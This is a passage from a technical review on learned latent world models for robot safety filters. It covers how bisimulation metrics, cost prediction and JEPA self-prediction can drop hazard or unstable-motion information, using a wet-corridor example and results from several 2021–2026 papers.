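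### The corridor with a reward

Suppose the corridor robot always drives forward and receives a reward of 1 for entering the last cell and 0 for every other step. With a discount of 0.9, the value is 1 in the third cell, 0.9 in the second and 0.81 in the first. As before, the third cell is sometimes wet, and entering it then is a violation.

If the wet floor changes neither the robot's motion nor its reward, a wet and a dry corridor give the same rewards at the same times. The reward difference in the formula for d is then 0 at every step, so the distance between wet and dry is 0 in every cell. The two may share a latent, and the reward, value and transition losses would not show it. The result can be the position-only latent from the first section, which removed none of the 0.469 bits of uncertainty about the next step. The losses do not train the encoder to keep the difference between wet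 and dry, but they do not force it to merge the two either, and a large encoder may keep the difference by accident.

Now suppose the robot's wheels slip and the wet cell delays it by one step. From the third cell, the dry robot's next rewards are 1, 0, 0 and so on, and the wet robot's are 0, 1, 0 and so on. With c_R = 1 and c_T = 0.9, the distance takes two steps to compute:

- After one step, the dry robot is in the last cell and the wet robot is still about to enter it. Their next rewards differ by 1 and they then end up in the same place, so the distance between them is 1.
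- In the third cell, the next rewards also differ by 1, so the distance there is 1 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.9.

The values in the third cell are 1 for the dry floor and 0.9 for the wet one, a difference of 0.1. The distance is 19 times larger because it adds up the absolute differences in reward at each step, while in the values the early loss and the later gain almost cancel. An encoder trained to match the distance would clearly separate wet from dry. One trained only to predict the value would have to resolve the 0.1 difference, which is well within the 0.38 that the DeepMDP bound allowed with losses of 0.01. TD-MPC2 also predicts the reward, and the next reward from the third cell is 1 or 0 depending on the floor, so its training pushes the latent more strongly to keep the difference.

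Even then, the latent encodes the delay but not whether the floor is dangerous. Suppose some corridors have a rubber mat in the third cell, which also delays the robot by one step but is safe. A corridor with a mat and one with a puddle give identical rewards at identical times, so the distance between them is 0 and a fiber can contain both. Reward determines a safety predicate only if every unsafe state differs in its rewards from every safe one.

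### When rewards are rare

The distance can also lose information that the task itself needs. Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong prove that under a fixed policy, no two states can be farther apart than c_R / (1 − c_T) times the largest difference in expected reward. If the policy has not yet found any reward, every distance is 0 and the encoder may map all states to one point, which they call embedding collapse. This could happen to an untrained corridor robot that only moves back and forth between the first two cells. The latent could lose even the robot's location, and the robot would then have trouble learning to reach the reward.

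They also found the opposite problem, embedding explosion. The training target for the distance uses the model's predicted next latents. If these predictions lie farther apart than the real latents, the target grows and the encoder spreads the latents to match it, which makes the next target larger. In a version of CartPole that gave a reward only when the pole was within 1% of the usual range of angles, DBC's latents grew this way and training failed.

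They prevent explosion by limiting the size of each latent. With c_R = 1, c_T = 0.9 and rewards between 0 and 1, two states can never be more than 10 apart, so keeping all latents within a ball of radius 5 is enough. To prevent collapse, they add an inverse dynamics loss, as in STARWM, and an intrinsic reward for steps that the agent's own model predicted badly.

On the sparse CartPole task, the method with only the size limit matched a standard algorithm that does not use bisimulation. With random numbers added to the input as distractors, the standard algorithm failed, while the method with both the size limit and intrinsic reward still succeeded. On Mountain Car, where a car must build up momentum to climb a hill, no method without intrinsic reward made progress.

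These additions make task learning more reliable but do little to retain information about a hazard that leaves the reward unchanged. The intrinsic reward fades as the model's predictions improve. The inverse dynamics loss ignores features that the agent cannot influence, such as a puddle that was there before the robot arrived and does not affect its motion. Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong count this as an advantage against distractors, but they warn that removing information unrelated to the task could lead to unsafe decisions in situations the agent has not seen.

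The weight on the future, c_T, also matters. Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong got surprisingly strong results with c_T lower than the discount. With c_T = 0.5, a difference in reward ten steps ahead counts for about 0.001 of its size, compared with 0.35 at c_T = 0.9. Setting c_T below the discount also adds a term to their bound on values. With c_T = 0.5 and a discount of 0.9, this term is 16, but values can differ by at most 10 when rewards lie between 0 and 1, so the bound guarantees nothing. They suggest that the value network, which trains with the full discount, may keep the longer-term information in the latent.

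In *Revisiting Bisimulation Metric for Robust Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) show that the distance can be 0 for states that clearly differ, and they revise it. In their example, each of two states has one action with a reward of 0 and one with a reward of 1, but the action with the reward of 1 differs between the states. The policy chooses between the actions at random, so the average reward is one half in both states and the distance is 0. Their revised distance compares the rewards of individual actions instead of the averages, and the weight on the future adapts during training. This improved two existing methods on simulated control tasks. It does not change the corridor result when the floor has no effect, because the individual rewards are then also the same.

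*JEPA-Bisim* (Toso, Shadunts et al., 2026) drops the reward term and compares only how states evolve. Its encoder reads the output of a frozen image encoder such as DINOv2. In maze navigation and block pushing, planning with JEPA-Bisim was more robust to changed backgrounds than planning with DINO-WM, and its latent was up to ten times smaller. Without a reward term, the formula reduces to d = c_T W, and a distance of 0 between all states satisfies it. *JEPA-Bisim* prevents this collapse with a loss that forces the latents to vary, but only in directions that the background does not dominate. In the maze, the main direction of variation in the image features mostly encoded background and layout, and a puddle that never moves would probably count as background.

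### High reward from a poor model

A high score for predicting future latents does not show that the latents have kept what the robot needs to predict. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider tested this on three simple simulated tasks with three models. DreamerV3 reconstructs images and predicts reward, TD-MPC2 predicts reward without reconstructing images, and LeWorldModel (LeWM) trains only on self-prediction and plans afterwards. Each model ran forward from the start of a recorded episode, receiving the recorded actions but no further observations. The score measures how closely its predicted latents match those the encoder computes from the real observations at the same moments, and 100% means they agree perfectly.

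The table gives four of their CartPole results. One model of each kind received the simulator's true state, and the other received a single image and the true velocities.

| Model and input | Prediction after 10 steps | After 30 steps | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| TD-MPC2, true state | 97.4% | 83.4% | 878 |
| TD-MPC2, one image and velocity | 79.5% | 5.0% | 865 |
| LeWM, true state | 100.0% | 99.9% | 757 |
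| LeWM, one image and velocity | 99.3% | 94.4% | 195 |

TD-MPC2 earned almost the same reward in both cases, although its 30-step predictions from images were close to useless. With three images and no velocities, its score was only 29.6% after ten steps. LeWM predicted well from images but earned a low reward. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider attribute this to the length of the task, because swinging the pole up takes longer than 30 steps and small errors are enough to spoil the plan.

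TD-MPC2 can succeed with poor long-range predictions partly because it executes only the first action of each plan and then encodes a new observation. Its policy and value networks may also have learned shortcuts that compensate for model errors. Neither helps a latent safety filter that learns its safety value from simulated trajectories, as the Skittles filter did. The filter in the simulated car test used trajectories of up to 25 steps, by which point some of these models no longer tracked the real system.

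All three models were least accurate on velocity. On CartPole images, DreamerV3's velocity error was 9.5% and the other two models' errors were 10 to 11%, compared with 0.7 to 2.3% when the models learned from the true state. The errors were largest at high speeds, where they matter most for collisions. The robot in the earlier example, which brakes at 2 m/s², needs 2.72 m to stop from 3.3 m/s. If the latent indicates 3 m/s, a check would allow for only 2.25 m.

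The three models had similar velocity errors even though LeWM never saw a reward and DreamerV3 also reconstructed images, so reward prediction alone can't explain the errors. Supplying the true velocities improved the predictions of TD-MPC2 and LeWM, but DreamerV3's ten-step score fell from 63.8% to 37.9%, possibly because its encoder received the velocities and its prediction network did not.

Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider also trained LeWM on CartPole states that they had scrambled with an invertible map, much as in their probing test. LeWM still solved the task with one layer of scrambling but failed with two. Because an invertible map preserves all the information in the state, the failure was in learning rather than sensing. They present all of these results as counterexamples from simple, deterministic systems, not as proof that every world model has these faults. None of the tasks included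 a hazard, so the study is relevant to safety only because it concerns quantities, such as velocity, that a safety predicate would need.

### Equal labels

In formal verification, where researchers prove properties of a system mathematically, bisimulation usually compares labels as well as, or instead of, rewards. A label is a yes-or-no fact about a state, such as "on a wet floor". Delgrange, Nowé and Pérez (2021), in *Distillation of RL Policies with Formal Guarantees via Variational Abstraction*, use this version for learned latent models. Their distance based on labels is

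d(x, y) = max{ γ W(P(x), P(y)), 1 if the labels of x and y differ and 0 if they agree }

In the corridor, a robot on a wet third cell and one on a dry third cell have different labels, so their distance is 1. In the second cell, the labels agree because neither robot is on a wet floor yet, but the next states are 1 apart, so the distance is 0.9. In the first cell it is 0.81. These distances are the same whether or not the wet floor slows the robot, and the rubber mat is now at distance 1 from the puddle. Although the label describes only the present, the distance therefore also separates states by what will happen later. A filter needs this to recognize failures before they become inevitable.

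Delgrange and colleagues start from a trained policy and learn a latent model with finitely many states that imitates its behavior, so that existing verification software can check the model. The encoder must never map two states with different labels to the same latent. They guarantee this by copying each state's labels directly into reserved bits of the latent.

For events such as reaching an unsafe state, they bound the average gap between the true probability and the latent model's probability by γ L_P / (1 − γ), where L_P is now the average transition loss. Both probabilities discount later events, and the bound does not include the reward loss. With γ = 0.9 and L_P = 0.01, the bound is 0.09, which is too loose to verify that failures occur less than 1% of the time. Verifying that would require an L_P of about 0.001. They can estimate an upper bound on L_P from experience, and by their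 formula about 22,000 steps are enough to get within 0.01 of that upper bound with 95% confidence.

The bound is an average over the states the policy visits. As with DeepMDP, the corresponding guarantee for two particular states with the same latent is weak when one of them is rare. Preserving the labels also does not ensure that the rest of the latent is informative. In CartPole, the latent space collapsed to two states under ordinary sampling of the training data, and Delgrange and colleagues prevented this by sampling poorly represented transitions more often.

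The method also assumes that the labels are known. In a simulator, a program can compute them from the true state. On a real robot, a person or a sensor has to supply them.

### Predicting violations alongside reward

Reinforcement learning can bring in safety more simply by treating violations as a second signal. *Safe Reinforcement Learning From Pixels Using a Stochastic Latent Representation* introduced Safe SLAC, in which an agent receives separate reward and safety signals. The latent model learns to predict both, and a safety critic, a network that estimates future violations, helps to train the policy. SafeDreamer similarly brings cost prediction into the Dreamer family. An engineer can also add safety labels to the latent of an existing planner.

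Adding a cost signal is a strong reply to the corridor example. If the robot receives a cost of 1 for entering a wet cell, wet and dry cells produce different training targets even when the reward and the motion are identical. Suppose the model predicts the probability of a violation and trains with the usual logarithmic loss. If the encoder merges wet and dry, the model's best prediction is 10% every time the robot is in the second cell. The extra loss is then 0.469 bits on average, the same as the uncertainty computed in the first section. Value equivalence also supports training on the cost, since the future cost is one more function for which the model has to give correct updates.

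The incentive depends on how often the hazard occurs. If the floor is wet once in a thousand crossings, merging adds only 0.011 bits of loss per crossing, about a fortieth as much. A latent with limited capacity could then use the space for something that lowers the other losses more, as happens when latents trained on reconstruction drop small objects. Raising the weight of the cost loss or training more often on recorded violations would counter this, if the data contain any.

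Getting such data can require the failures the method should prevent. Ji and Filieri (2023), in *Probabilistic Counterexample Guidance for Safer Reinforcement Learning*, let an agent discover which states are unsafe as it explores. Their method divides the states seen so far into boxes and merges neighboring boxes only if they have the same safe or unsafe label and similar chances of leading to safe and unsafe states. It may mark a safe state as unsafe, but it never marks a visited unsafe state as safe. It then builds small simulations of how failures occurred and trains the agent in them. In preliminary experiments, this reduced violations during exploration by an average of 40.3% compared with standard algorithms. But the method treats every region as safe until the agent enters an unsafe state there, so it cannot prevent the first failure of each kind.

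A single cost signal also merges different hazards. If a wet floor and broken glass both cost 1 and affect motion in the same way, the latent needs to record only that the next cell is forbidden. That is enough for a robot that has to avoid both, but not if the operator later allows it to cross wet floors in an emergency while still forbidding glass.

The same problem is more serious for constraints nobody anticipated during training. Suppose workers lay fresh varnish in the third cell, and the operator wants the robot to keep off it. If no reward, cost or label ever depended on how the floor looked, varnished and bare floors may have the same latent. In that case, a new classifier trained on the latents could not tell them apart. Specifying the constraint with an image, as AnySafe allows, would not help either, because the image of the varnish would have the same latent as a bare floor.

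## A visible signal that cannot be predicted

Self-prediction trains a model without reward, using only the transition loss. This loss is the gap between the next latent the model predicts and the one the encoder computes from the next image. Researchers call this kind of model a joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. The latent can encode a hazard that does not affect the reward, but only if the hazard is predictable.

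*V-JEPA 2* (Assran, Bardes et al., 2025) pre-trains a JEPA on more than a million hours of internet video. The model is meant to represent predictable things, such as the path of a moving object, and to ignore unpredictable details, such as the exact position of each blade of grass. *Predictive Objectives Discard Exogenous Control-Relevant Features* (Pendharkar, 2026) tests a feature that is as hard to predict as the grass but determines the best action.

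### Why self-prediction needs a guard

The prediction loss alone allows the latent to collapse, since an encoder that maps every image to the same vector makes prediction perfect. JEPAs differ mainly in how they prevent this. *LeWorldModel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026) adds a loss that pushes the latents toward a Gaussian distribution with the same spread in every direction. Assran and colleagues compute the target latents with a slowly updated copy of the encoder and block training from adjusting the target to suit the prediction. DINO-WM avoids the problem by freezing a pre-trained encoder.

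All of these guards make the latent vary, but none specifies which features it should vary with. *LeJEPA* (2025) compares designing such guards to a game of Whac-A-Mole and points out that a degenerate latent can satisfy some of them. *AVL-JEPA* (2026) adds that most of them protect overall statistics such as variance and rank but do not address the selective loss of particular information.

### What a coin flip costs

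Suppose the image contains a lamp that is on or off at random in each step. Let c = 1 when it is on and c = −1 when it is off, and let the latent store the lamp as s·c, where s is how strongly the latent represents it. The current value gives no information about the next one, so the best prediction is 0 and the average squared error is s². The prediction loss therefore penalizes representing the lamp and pushes s toward zero.

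If the lamp instead repeats its last value with probability p, the best prediction becomes (2p − 1)·s·c, and the error is 4p(1 − p)s². This is 0.36s² at p = 0.9, about 0.04s² at p = 0.99, and zero for a lamp that never changes during an episode. A steady lamp can therefore supply the variation a guard requires with less prediction error than a flickering one.

The factor 2p − 1 also appears in theoretical results. Tang, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Self-Predictive Learning for Reinforcement Learning*, prove that in an idealized linear setting, self-prediction moves the latent toward the eigenvectors of the transition matrix with the largest absolute eigenvalues. An eigenvector is a pattern over states that one step of the dynamics only rescales, and its eigenvalue is the scaling factor. For the lamp, the pattern "on versus off" has eigenvalue 2p − 1, which is 0 for a coin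 flip, so it ranks last in this ordering. Littwin and colleagues (2024), in *How JEPA Avoids Noisy Features*, find a bias toward features with high regression coefficients. The coefficient from regressing the lamp's next value on its current one is also 2p − 1.

De Melo Costa, Ahn and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Drive vs. Decay* that there may be a threshold. In their linear JEPA, each direction of the latent grows early in training if the product of two factors exceeds 1, and dies out otherwise. The data factor measures how much of a feature carries over between two views of the input, and the other factor depends on the predictor. Their views are masked and unmasked versions of one input. If the views were successive frames, the lamp's data factor would be 2p − 1, so a lamp with p = 0.9 would survive only if the predictor's factor were above 1.25. A lamp set by a coin flip (p = 0.5) would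 die out with any predictor.

### Controllable and relevant

Whether losing the lamp matters depends on what the lamp is for. *Denoised MDPs* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2022) sorts information by whether the agent's actions affect it and whether it affects the reward. The paper's example is a person who opens a curtain to let in sunlight.

- The curtain is controllable and relevant.
- A bird on the windowsill, which the movement scares away, is controllable but irrelevant.
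- The weather is relevant but uncontrollable.
- A plane in the distance is neither.

A feature that the agent's actions do not affect is exogenous, like the weather and the plane.

Wang and colleagues argue that only the curtain matters for the decision, because opening it is best in any weather. An exogenous feature such as the weather can be ignored when it evolves on its own, does not affect the controllable features, and only adds to or subtracts from the reward. They give traffic lights as an example of an exogenous feature that a driver cannot ignore. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Learning World Models with Identifiable Factorization*, go further, arguing for keeping everything that affects the reward, including surrounding vehicles and the weather on the road.

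Safety predicates rarely meet the adding-up condition. Whether a car runs a red light depends on both the light and the car, and a robot slips in the corridor only if a cell is wet and the robot enters it.

Some recent world models nevertheless plan on only the controllable part of the latent. *CF-JEPA* (Byrd, Wright and Ha, 2026) splits the latent into 128 numbers predicted using the action and 64 predicted without it, and its planner uses only the 128. In a task where an arm reaches for a target, it succeeded in 48% of trials when colored rectangles cluttered the image, compared with 7% for LeWM. On clean images it succeeded in 61%, compared with 86% for LeWM. An obstacle that moves by itself belongs in the 64 numbers the planner does not use, so a safety filter for such a model should read both parts.

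*CausalDreamer* (Jha, Lukas and colleagues, 2026) uses all four categories. Two groups of numbers in its latent, one controllable and one not, predict the reward, but all four groups together have to rebuild the original latent. A hazard that the reward ignores can therefore remain in the other two groups.

### One bit in a corner

Pendharkar's main environment produces grayscale images of 12 by 12 pixels. A patch of 3 by 3 pixels in one corner shows a single bit, and the rest is a striped background that shifts in a fixed way at each step. When the bit is relevant, the agent earns a reward of 1 if its action matches the bit and 0 if not. When the bit is controllable, the action toggles it. When it is exogenous, it repeats its last value with probability p. The experiment varies p from 0.5 (a coin flip) to 1 (constant), which changes how predictable the bit is but not its relevance. So if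 a latent drops a relevant bit at 0.5 but keeps it at 1, irrelevance can't be the reason.

He trained the same encoder with six objectives. One reconstructs the image, and another is a plain JEPA. The other four each add one thing to the JEPA: the action as a predictor input, a controllability loss that recovers the action from successive latents, a similar inverse dynamics loss used to test the effect of the data-collection policy, or a reward signal. He then froze each encoder and trained a linear probe to read the bit from the latent. Guessing scores 0.50, and he counts the bit as retained if the probe scores 0.75 or above.

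The table gives his probe accuracies with the knob at 0.5, averaged over three training runs. The data for the inverse dynamics row came from a policy that mostly chose the best action.

| Objective | Controllable, relevant | Controllable, irrelevant | Exogenous, irrelevant | Exogenous, relevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| JEPA | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
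| JEPA with actions | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| JEPA, controllability loss | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| JEPA, inverse dynamics | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.51 | 1.00 |
| JEPA with reward | 1.00 | 0.51 | 0.52 | 1.00 |

The last column shows the main result. When the data came from random actions, all four reward-free JEPAs scored 0.51 or 0.52 on the exogenous relevant bit, and their estimated mutual information with it was zero. Reconstruction and the reward-grounded JEPA scored 1.00 and retained the full bit. The bit was visible in the observations, so the reward-free JEPAs lost it entirely in their encoders.

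The inverse dynamics score of 1.00 depends on the actions in the data. The best action equals the bit, so a representation trained to recover good actions has to retain the bit. With random actions, the same objective scored only 0.52. Similarly, training with this loss on recordings of a driver who stops at red lights would encourage the representation to retain the light, while training on random driving would not. Robot data often includes much random motion, as in the Skittles experiment.

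The two columns for controllable bits do not fit Pendharkar's explanation well. He writes in the introduction that every objective keeps a feature that is controllable and relevant, but the plain JEPA and the JEPA with actions both missed it. The plain JEPA's failure makes sense, because it does not receive the actions and so cannot predict a bit that random actions toggle. The JEPA with actions had the information it needed to predict the bit, so unpredictability does not account for every failure in the table. Perhaps toggling is hard to learn, since neither the bit nor the action alone predicts the next value. The 0.67 for the controllability loss is also unreliable, because it comes from one run that scored 1.00 and two that stayed near chance.

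Varying how predictable the bit is gives cleaner evidence. In a second environment with 32-by-32-pixel images, the JEPA's accuracy was 1.00 when the bit never changed and 0.61 when it was a coin flip, with a wide spread between runs. Reconstruction scored 1.00 in both cases.

### A rich latent with one thing missing

A probe at chance could also mean that the whole latent had collapsed. To rule this out, Pendharkar measured effective rank, which is roughly the number of independent directions in which the latents vary. De Melo Costa and colleagues write it as

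effective rank = exp(−Σ pᵢ log pᵢ)

The singular values of a matrix of latents measure how far the latents spread in each direction, and pᵢ is the i-th singular value divided by the sum of all the singular values. The effective rank is 1 if all the spread is in one direction and 40 if it is equal across 40 directions. The encoders that dropped the bit had effective ranks of 38 to 42. They still represented a lot about the image, so the loss was selective.

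Effective rank is useless for detecting the loss of a single bit, because the bit accounts for only about one direction out of 40 and losing it hardly changes the effective rank. An engineer who monitored only for collapse would therefore think the model was healthy.

In a third environment, a small grid world, the encoders that dropped the bit had effective ranks of about 3, below the 5 that Pendharkar requires before he calls a loss selective. He attributes the low rank to the simple images, which is plausible because reconstruction retained the bit perfectly with an effective rank of 3.3.

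### Bigger latents and a few labels

Enlarging the latent from 16 to 1,024 numbers raised the plain JEPA's accuracy on the exogenous relevant bit only from 0.51 to 0.56. The reward-grounded version scored 1.00 at sizes up to 512 and 0.91 at 1,024, a drop Pendharkar attributes to too little training at that size. Even 16 numbers can easily hold one bit, so the training objective is the limit here.

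The reward-grounded JEPA reached an accuracy of 0.72 with reward labels on 1% of the training steps, 0.77 with 2%, and 1.00 with 5%. Pendharkar writes in the abstract that 2% "recovers the feature", which is true by his threshold of 0.75, but a safety check that misreads the signal 23% of the time would be a poor one. The labels were also unusually informative, because the bit took each value about half of the time. His training set has 20,000 steps, so 2% is 400 labels. For a hazard present in 1% of steps, 400 random labels would include about four examples of it.

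He suggests that a small reward-trained adapter on top of a frozen JEPA encoder may be enough to prevent the loss of information in larger models. That can work only if the frozen encoder still retains the information.

### A danger signal outside the reward

Pendharkar did not test safety signals, so applying his results to them is an inference. "Relevant" in his design means relevant to the reward, so a warning lamp that does not affect the reward counts as exogenous and irrelevant, however dangerous it is to miss. On that kind of bit, the reward-grounded JEPA scored 0.52, the same as the plain JEPA. Adding reward helps retain only the signals that the reward depends on. If engineers add a reward penalty for ignoring the lamp, it becomes relevant, and the result for the relevant bit should apply.

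Only reconstruction retained all four kinds of bit, and the test favored it because the patch was large. The patch covers 9 of 144 pixels, about 6% of the image, while the 2 by 2 object in the earlier example covers 0.1%. Combining reconstruction with a temporal objective may work better than using either alone. *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents* (2026) combined them in a toy setting where a temporal objective alone could succeed by capturing only the predictable part of the observation. The combined objective rebuilt the observation nearly as well as reconstruction alone, and its next-latent error was almost 50 times lower.

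Engineers already build safety checks on JEPA latents. *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* (2026) uses a JEPA to predict progress and risk, but states that the safety guarantee comes from a separate rule-based shield and its fallback actions, not from the world model. *JEPA-Shield* (2026) translates predicted latents back into physical motion and checks the constraints on that motion, with an allowance for prediction error. It also decodes the current unsafe regions from the features of a frozen JEPA encoder, so it depends on that encoder having retained information about them.

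### Coin flips and real hazards

The evidence comes from tiny synthetic images, three training runs per result and a bit that is usually completely random. Pendharkar says he has not shown a failure in V-JEPA 2 or any other pre-trained model, and cannot say how often such features occur in natural data. Large JEPAs do well on broader tests. *Latent Video Prediction for World Modeling* (2026) compared several ways of pre-training on video and found that latent prediction gave the most consistently capable representations, including for planning from degraded images. This doesn't contradict Pendharkar, because a model can be the best overall and still drop one signal.

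Predictability is the more serious limit, since real hazards are seldom coin flips. Suppose a warning lamp comes on with probability 1% in each step and, once on, stays on with probability 90%. Nobody can predict when it will come on, but the eigenvalue for "on versus off" is 0.99 + 0.9 − 1 = 0.89, so self-prediction has a good reason to retain it. If the lamp instead flashes for single steps at random, the eigenvalue is 0, however rare or common the flashes are. What counts is how long the signal lasts. (Tang and colleagues prove their result only for symmetric transitions, which these lamps don't have, so the numbers are a rough guide.)

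The puddle in the corridor is there for the whole crossing, so it is predictable. A JEPA may even be more likely to encode it, since Toso and colleagues observe that these models overemphasize slowly changing features.

Brief hazards, such as a spark or a single flash of a fault light, are the most exposed to the failure Pendharkar reports. No world model could foresee them in a simulated trajectory, even with a perfect latent, so losing them from the latent matters only for the check on the current image. The experiment offers little guidance on hazards that last longer than a flash but not as long as a puddle, because Pendharkar gives figures only for the two extreme settings.

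## Unstable motion that the latent drops

Pendharkar's models lost an unpredictable signal, but self-prediction can also lose motion that follows exact, simple rules. In *Preserving Unstable Modes Through Inverse Dynamics in JEPA World Models*, Toso, LeCun and colleagues (2026) prove that a model can predict its own latent perfectly even when the latent omits the motion that makes a robot fall over.

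### A falling pole

CartPole is the usual example. Close to upright, the pole's motion is a mixture of two patterns, which engineers call modes. With the masses and pole length that Toso and colleagues use, they look like this:

- The pole leans by 1° and swings back toward upright at 4.65° per second. It slows down as it goes and comes to rest upright.
- The pole leans by 1° and falls further at 4.65° per second. The lean doubles about every 0.15 seconds and would be 100 times larger after one second, if the small-angle approximation held that long.

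The first mode decays on its own, but the second is unstable. If the mixture contains any of the second mode, the pole falls over without correction.

For small deviations, the dynamics are linear. If x is the state and a the action, then

x′ = Ax + Ba

where x′ is the next state and A and B are fixed matrices. A mode is an eigenvector v of A, a pattern that one step only rescales: Av = λv. It decays if |λ| < 1 and is unstable if |λ| > 1. With steps of 0.02 seconds, the pole's two modes have λ of about 0.91 and 1.10. The position of the cart has λ = 1, because a resting cart stays where it is.

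Suppose an encoder stores the pole's motion as one number, the angle minus the angular velocity divided by 4.65. A balanced pole gives 0, and so does a pole that leans by 1° and falls at 4.65° per second, because 1 − 4.65/4.65 = 0. The two states lie on the same fiber and continue to share one as the pole falls.

### The eigenvector test

Toso and colleagues ask when a controller that reads only the latent can stabilize such a system, meaning that it brings every starting state to rest. Their encoder is linear, so the latent is z = Fx plus a constant. They assume that a controller with access to the full state could do the job, and that the sensors reveal the full state over time, so any failure comes from the encoder. Their Lemma 1 states that a controller using the history of latents can stabilize the system if and only if no nonzero v satisfies all three of

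Av = λv, Fv = 0, |λ| ≥ 1

Every mode that does not decay must affect the latent, but the encoder can drop modes that decay. Control theorists call this condition detectability.

To see that the condition is necessary, suppose such a v exists and start the system from two states that differ by v. Their latents are equal, so the controller takes the same action in both cases. One step later the states differ by λv, so their latents are still equal, and the same holds at every later step. After t steps the states differ by λᵗv, which never shrinks, so the controller can't bring both to rest.

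In the other direction, the controller can run a copy of the dynamics and correct its estimate of the state whenever the real latent differs from the one the copy predicts. Some choice of corrections makes the estimation error go to zero if and only if the system is detectable. The controller can then act on the estimate as if it were the state.

Detectability is a much weaker requirement than keeping the whole state. A latent that retains the cart's position and the pole's angle meets this requirement, although it contains neither velocity. The controller can infer both velocities from how the latent changes over time, but a safety check that reads one latent at a time cannot.

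### Zero loss without the unstable mode

The standard JEPA recipe combines the prediction loss with a term meant to prevent collapse, here SIGReg, the Gaussian loss of LeWorldModel. Lemma 2 states that for some unstable systems and data distributions, an encoder that drops every unstable mode minimizes both terms.

The construction splits the state into stable and unstable coordinates, where the stable ones evolve independently of the unstable ones. The encoder keeps only the stable coordinates, so a linear predictor can forecast the latent without error. If the stable coordinates are Gaussian in the data, the encoder can also rescale them to have the same variance in every direction, which satisfies SIGReg. Both losses are then at their minimum, so changing their relative weight does not rule out this encoder.

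One of the paper's examples has an unstable coordinate u and a stable coordinate s:

u′ = 1.25u + a
s′ = 0.85s + 0.6a

Suppose that s has a standard deviation of 0.3 in the training data and that the recorded actions are random, with a standard deviation of 0.26, just enough to keep the spread of s constant. The latent z = s/0.3 is then a standard Gaussian at every step and obeys z′ = 0.85z + 2a exactly, so the prediction error is zero for every state and action.

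This is what happens from u = 0.01 and s = 0.3 when the controller does nothing:

| Step | Predicted latent | Actual latent | s | u |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.300 | 0.01 |
| 10 | 0.197 | 0.197 | 0.059 | 0.09 |
| 20 | 0.039 | 0.039 | 0.012 | 0.87 |
| 30 | 0.008 | 0.008 | 0.002 | 8.08 |

In the latent space, the system appears to settle at its goal while its true state diverges. Cao and Bansal's filter, which compares predicted and observed latents, would not raise an alarm either.

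The lemma shows that the losses permit this encoder, but training might not find it, since an encoder that kept only u would also predict perfectly. So Toso and colleagues trained linear models on this system with a one-dimensional latent, and on a linearized CartPole, which has four state variables, with a three-dimensional latent. In both, the model trained with SIGReg learned a badly misaligned unstable direction, and the controller built on it failed to stabilize the system. In a third system, where they replaced the factor 1.25 with 0.25 so that everything decays, dropping a mode does not harm stability.

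The data in the first system made the failure likely because starting states varied 30 times more along the stable direction than along the unstable one. Toso and colleagues defend this as realistic, since a policy that avoids disasters rarely deviates far in the dangerous direction. I think that is right for most robot logs, so more of the same data probably won't fix the problem.

### Recovering the actions

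Toso and colleagues remedy this with an inverse dynamics loss over a longer stretch of time, which they call endpoint inverse dynamics. They train a decoder to recover all H actions between two moments from the latents at those two moments.

In the example above, a push of 1 followed by a push of −0.85 leaves s where it would have been without the pushes, but moves u by 0.4. An encoder that keeps only s therefore produces the same final latent with and without the pushes, and no decoder can distinguish the two cases from that latent. Recovering the actions requires an encoder that keeps u.

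Theorem 1 generalizes this to any linear system. If a linear decoder recovers the actions without error, the encoder must retain every direction in which H actions can move the state. If those directions include all the non-decaying modes, the latent passes the eigenvector test.

The theorem requires that, from almost every starting state, each of the H actions in the recorded sequences can change a little independently of the others. Data from a fixed feedback rule fails this condition because the starting state determines every later action, so a decoder could work out the actions from the first latent alone. Near an unstable equilibrium, meeting this condition means randomly pushing a machine that is about to fall, which is easy to arrange in a simulator.

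The number of steps, H, also matters. With H = 1, the encoder that keeps only s passes, since a = (z′ − 0.85z)/2 recovers each action perfectly. With H = 2, perfect recovery requires a latent of at least two numbers, because one number can't encode two independent actions. So in this example the guarantee holds only for a latent as large as the state. The same counting applies to any linear system with one action per step, where producing a pure unstable mode takes as many steps as there are state variables. Linearized CartPole needs four steps, but the paper's image experiments used H = 3, so an encoder there could drop the unstable mode and still recover all three actions.

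In practice, Toso and colleagues use the loss to encourage recovery but do not rely on it being perfect. Their Theorem 2 gives a reason to expect the loss to favor keeping the unstable direction. The effects of actions on unstable modes grow with time, while their effects on stable modes fade. In the example, one random push with a variance of 1 gives u a variance of 1 and s a variance of 0.36. After five such pushes, the variances are 14.8 and 1.04. Over longer horizons, a larger share of the actions' visible effect lies along the unstable direction. Both linear models trained with the endpoint loss kept that direction, and their controllers stabilized the systems.

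### CartPole, Walker2D and PointMaze

The nonlinear experiments used camera images together with direct measurements of the robot's state. For CartPole, these measurements contained all four state variables.

Toso and colleagues tested each CartPole model with three controllers. A linear quadratic regulator (LQR) approximates the learned predictor with a linear model around the upright position and computes a feedback rule from it. A sampling planner simulates many random action sequences in the latent space, keeps the best and replans at every step. A gradient planner improves one sequence by differentiating through the predictor. The table gives success rates over ten trials of 300 steps and the share of steps during which the LQR kept the system close to upright.

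| Training | LQR | Steps near upright | Sampling planner | Gradient planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True dynamics, no learning | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| One-step prediction, SIGReg | 0% | 20% | 100% | 90% |
| Multi-step prediction, SIGReg | 0% | 25% | 100% | 100% |
| One-step prediction, endpoint loss | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Multi-step prediction, endpoint loss and SIGReg | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

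The planner columns limit what we can conclude from the striking LQR column. The sampling planner balanced the pole every time using the SIGReg encoders' latents, which no controller could have done if those encoders had dropped the unstable mode. The failure was in the predictor's local model of how the pole starts to fall. Toso and colleagues accept that these models retain enough information for replanning. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the endpoint loss improves the learned dynamics around an unstable point, but weak evidence that ordinary JEPA training erases unstable modes outside the linear examples.

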